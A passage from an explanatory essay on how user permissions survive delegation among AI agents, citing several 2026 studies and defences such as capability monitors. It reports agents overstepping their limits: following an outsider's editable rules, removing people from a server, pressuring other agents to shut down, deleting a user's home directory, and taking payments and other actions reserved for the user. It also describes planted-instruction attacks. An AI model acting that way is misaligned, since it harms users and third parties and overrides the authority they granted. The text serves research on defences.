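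The list of emails is harder to classify, because the agent may have known that the researcher wasn't the owner and helped him anyway. Shapira and colleagues say that agents lack a "stakeholder model", a coherent representation of whom they serve and what they owe everyone else, and tend to satisfy whoever is most urgent, recent or coercive. That description also fits a ranking failure.

One agent also spread an outsider's influence to another. A researcher persuaded it to adopt a "constitution" stored in an online document that he could still edit. When he added new rules, the agent followed them, removing people from the server and trying to get other agents to shut down. Without being asked, it sent a second agent the link to the document. A chain of agents can therefore pass on authority that came from someone with no right to grant it.

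The agents resisted some attacks, including more than 14 variations on fake administrator tags. Shapira and colleagues set out to find vulnerabilities, not to measure how often they occur, so the cases show only that these failures are possible in a realistic setting.

### Restrictions that disappear

In July 2026, a user asked Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to clean up one project directory, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI traced the deletion to an agent with full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites this incident as a reason to study how permissions survive delegation when there is no attacker.

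Xu and colleagues wrote 600 office tasks that combine work the user wants done with actions the user has reserved. In one task, the agent must check vendor payments and prepare a batch, but must not issue any payment before the user approves. The agents have the tools for both the requested work and the reserved actions.

A single agent took a reserved action in 0.4 percent of tasks, averaged over five models. Networks of equal agents did so in 0.7 percent. When supervisors divided the work and passed it down to workers, the rate was 11.7 percent. It rose from 2.7 percent with one level of supervision to 19.8 percent with three, while the share of tasks completed rose by only 4.6 points. (Deeper hierarchies also had more workers and more handoffs, but equally large networks of equals stayed below 1 percent.)

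Xu and colleagues tested one explanation, that each handoff gives the restriction another chance to disappear, by having a language model judge whether the main restriction had reached the agent doing the work. More than seven in ten losses happened at the first handoff, and losses did not consistently increase with depth. The table gives the results for three levels of supervision.

| Model | Took a reserved action | Restriction lost or weakened |
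|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 26.2% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 33.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.0% | 50.5% |
| Sol supervising Nano workers | 39.5% | 67.5% |

In the first four rows, lost restrictions can't explain most of the violations. Even if every loss led to a violation, Qwen still took reserved actions with the restriction apparently intact in at least 32 percent of tasks. When the researchers compared the judge with human labels, it missed about one loss in six, far too few to explain the remaining violations.

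The workers may have seen the restriction and ignored it, which would be a compliance failure. Or they may have taken the supervisor's instruction as the approval that only the user could give, which would be a tracking failure because it puts the supervisor in the user's role. The restriction the judge looked for may also not have covered every action that needed the user's approval. To separate the first two explanations, an experimenter could add "The user has not approved anything yet" to every handoff. If violations fell sharply, many workers had probably mistaken the supervisor's instruction for the user's approval.

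GPT-5.6 Sol shows the opposite pattern. It often dropped the restriction when it divided up a task, but its workers rarely took the reserved action. When Sol supervised workers running the smaller Nano model, violations occurred in 39.5 percent of tasks. This arrangement is attractive to companies because the workers are cheap, and testing Sol alone would not reveal the problem.

The experiment shows that a model's behaviour on its own is a poor predictor of its behaviour in a chain of agents. It doesn't confirm the prediction that nested roles fail before flat ones, because the experiment didn't require agents to work out who had authorised whom.

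### Responsibility and competing users

Agents in a team can also fail when it is clear whose permission they have. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked a manager agent and eight coding agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had to balance catching nearly every case against keeping costs down. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than a single agent's program. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and 5 points or less with the remaining two.

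Agents in a team were less likely than single agents to test the complete program, and less likely to fix a problem if they found one. Across the models, these behaviours statistically accounted for 84 percent of the gap between single agents and teams. This suggests that the behaviours contributed to the gap but doesn't prove it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. The connection was also weaker on a second task, a news recommender.

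Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program raised the sepsis detection rate by an average of 26 percentage points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The responsible coder could also change any part of the program, so the benefit may not come from the assigned responsibility alone.

This study is about responsibility rather than binding. All the agents worked towards the same goals and had no users to mix up. It relates to roles because nobody was in charge of the program's overall safety until the manager appointed a lead. An assistant could identify Maya, Leo and Omar perfectly and still leave the medication list unchecked because it assumed the booking agent would check it.

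*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one agent serving every user with a team in which each user had their own agent, across 77 scenarios in which users had different goals. When the users were researchers sharing a limited computing budget, a single Claude Opus 5 agent achieved 64 percent of the best possible result, while a team whose members could message one another achieved 30 percent. Much of this gap comes from incentives and coordination, since each agent had its own user's jobs to finish and nobody set priorities for the group. Adding a team lead told to rank the jobs by value helped teams of every size.

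Another setting comes closer to role binding. The agents placed a group order or made a booking, and one user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. The request was almost always sent to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had it in context when ordering in only 47 to 67 percent of cases. In the rest, it hadn't read the message and so couldn't bind the request to the user. When software blocked the order until the agent had read its messages, 73 percent of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46 percent when the researchers repeated the runs unchanged.

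An agent honoured the request only 56 to 68 percent of the time, even with the request in its context. Some of these failures could be swap errors, but Paliskara and colleagues did not measure those. Their results favour a single shared agent for coordination, but such an agent has to keep every user's goals and secrets apart in one context.

### Permissions outside the model's text

If an agent might lose or misread a permission, developers can store the permission in ordinary software and check each action against it. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes a capability-based system that does this. A program called a monitor keeps a record, called a grant, of what each agent may do. The agents propose actions, and the monitor allows or refuses them.

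Suppose Maya asks her assistant to send Leo's medication list to the clinic, and Leo has agreed. The assistant uses a document agent to tidy the list and send it. Their grants might look like this.

| | Assistant | Document agent |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Leo's care | Leo's care: prepare the list |
| Data | Discharge papers, medication list | Medication list |
| Operations | Read, rewrite, send, delegate | Rewrite, send |
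| Recipients | Maya, the clinic | The clinic |
| Further delegations | 1 | 0 |

An agent can pass on only part of what it has. If $p$ is the purpose, $L$ the data, $O$ the operations, $S$ the recipients and $d$ the number of further delegations, the new grant (marked with a prime) must satisfy

$$p' \preceq p, \quad L' \subseteq L, \quad O' \subseteq O, \quad S' \subseteq S, \quad d' < d,$$

where $p' \preceq p$ means that the new purpose is the same as the old one or a part of it. The request then proceeds as follows.

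1. Trusted software turns Maya's request into the assistant's grant. The program that connects to her mailbox labels the medication list, so a model can't relabel it as harmless.
2. The assistant requests a grant for the document agent. The monitor confirms that it is narrower than the assistant's own and issues it.
3. The text that the assistant passes on happens to include the stranger's email. The document agent takes the stranger's request for Maya's and proposes sending the list to the stranger. The monitor refuses, because the stranger is not among the permitted recipients.
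4. The document agent tries to create a helper that may write to the stranger. The monitor refuses this too, because the agent has no delegations left and could not add a recipient anyway.
5. The document agent proposes sending the list to the clinic. The holder of the grant, the purpose, the data, the operation and the recipient all match, so the monitor allows it.
6. Maya cancels the errand. The monitor revokes the assistant's grant and every grant that came from it, so the document agent can't send the list again later.

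In step 3, the document agent's tracking fails completely, but no harm follows. Marking sources inside the model would make that failure less likely, but the monitor doesn't depend on those marks. Unlike a filter that removes requests before the model sees them, the monitor leaves the agent with all its context and blocks only certain actions.

In tests with planted instructions, two open models proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 and 44 of 45 cases, and the monitor blocked every attempt. In 90 separate, longer conversations, it reduced leakage from 84 to 20 percent without preventing any task from being completed. Tran-Truong and colleagues also prove that a monitor that ignores the content and amount of the data cannot prevent every leak to an authorised recipient if outsiders can observe what that recipient receives.

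Because the grant lists data and recipients separately, a grant that covers the medication list and Maya's price limit, with Maya and the clinic as recipients, would let the assistant send the price limit to the clinic. The record would have the same flaw as a model that represents which people and permissions are present but not which permissions belong to whom. Two separate grants would fix this. But the assistant needs the limit to bargain, so anything it writes to Omar may depend on it. If the software treats every such message as containing the limit, the assistant can't make an offer. Otherwise, something has to check the messages for leaks.

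*CaMeL*, a system from 2025, tracks where each piece of data came from and checks every action before it takes place. Software with that information could refuse to send the list to an address from the stranger's email, even if the agent presented the address as the clinic's.

When agents run on different companies' computers, one monitor may not be able to see them all, so the agents can carry signed records of their permissions. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent that delegates signs the narrower permission it passes on. Before an action, the software follows the signatures from the last agent back to the original grant, and checks that no step widened the permission and that nobody has revoked any of the permissions in the chain. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes macaroons and Biscuit, two existing kinds of token with a similar property. Any holder can add restrictions to these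 tokens but can't remove them.

A signature proves that the assistant instructed the booking agent, but not that the instruction matched what Maya wanted. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that in long chains, every step can be authentic and the final action can still have little to do with the original authorisation.

### What the checks cost

Checks like these can also block legitimate work, and how much they block depends on who decides what each agent may do. Xu and colleagues compared two methods. In the first, a separate language model read only the user's original request and a description of the tools, then wrote a rule for each tool. Software checked every action against those rules, however many handoffs had taken place. In the second, each agent passed the rules to the next and could narrow them first.

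The first method reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations but did not eliminate them. It blocked at most 3.5 percent of the necessary actions and lowered task completion by 1.6 points overall. The second method eliminated unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5 percent of the necessary ones, and task completion fell by as much as 36.3 points. The supervising agents could not predict what the workers would need, so they passed on too few permissions.

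Narrowing permissions may not always reduce usefulness this much. Tran-Truong and colleagues also narrowed permissions at each step and reported no loss of completed tasks, but they used five workflows with known steps and wrote the starting permissions from templates. In *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026), a system that checks each action against what the agent has already done lowered usefulness by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two settings of AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. For an open-ended errand like Maya's, checking actions against her original request is safer, because a supervising agent may not know in advance which permissions the booking agent will need.

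### What Maya meant, and for whom

All these systems start from a permission that somebody has already written down. Tran-Truong and colleagues state that their monitor doesn't infer what a user intends or correct a permission that is too broad. If Maya writes "Send the clinic whatever they need", something has to decide whether that includes the medication list, and none of the later checks will catch a mistake in that decision.

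Language models can distinguish required work from work the user has reserved fairly well when the user is explicit. The model that wrote the rules for Xu and colleagues made this distinction with 97.7 to 99.2 percent accuracy, averaged so that each category counted equally. But every task stated what the user had reserved, and even small errors add up over a long errand.

The assistant can ask Maya when it is unsure. Her answer should come through a button or login that the assistant can't imitate, because coding assistants have mistaken their own words for a user's approval. If it asks too often, she may start to approve requests without reading them. Xu and colleagues automatically approved every confirmation request in their main runs, so their results don't show how much a careful user would help.

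If Leo has not agreed to share his medication list, a grant in Maya's name would still have valid signatures, and every agent below her would stay within its limits. The software would need a separate record of Leo's consent.

The grant in the table also has no line for the person the errand is meant to help. It lists "Leo's care" as the purpose, but the monitor only compares that label with another label. If Leo prefers afternoons and the booking agent chooses mornings to suit Maya's diary, the agent still stays within its permissions at every step.
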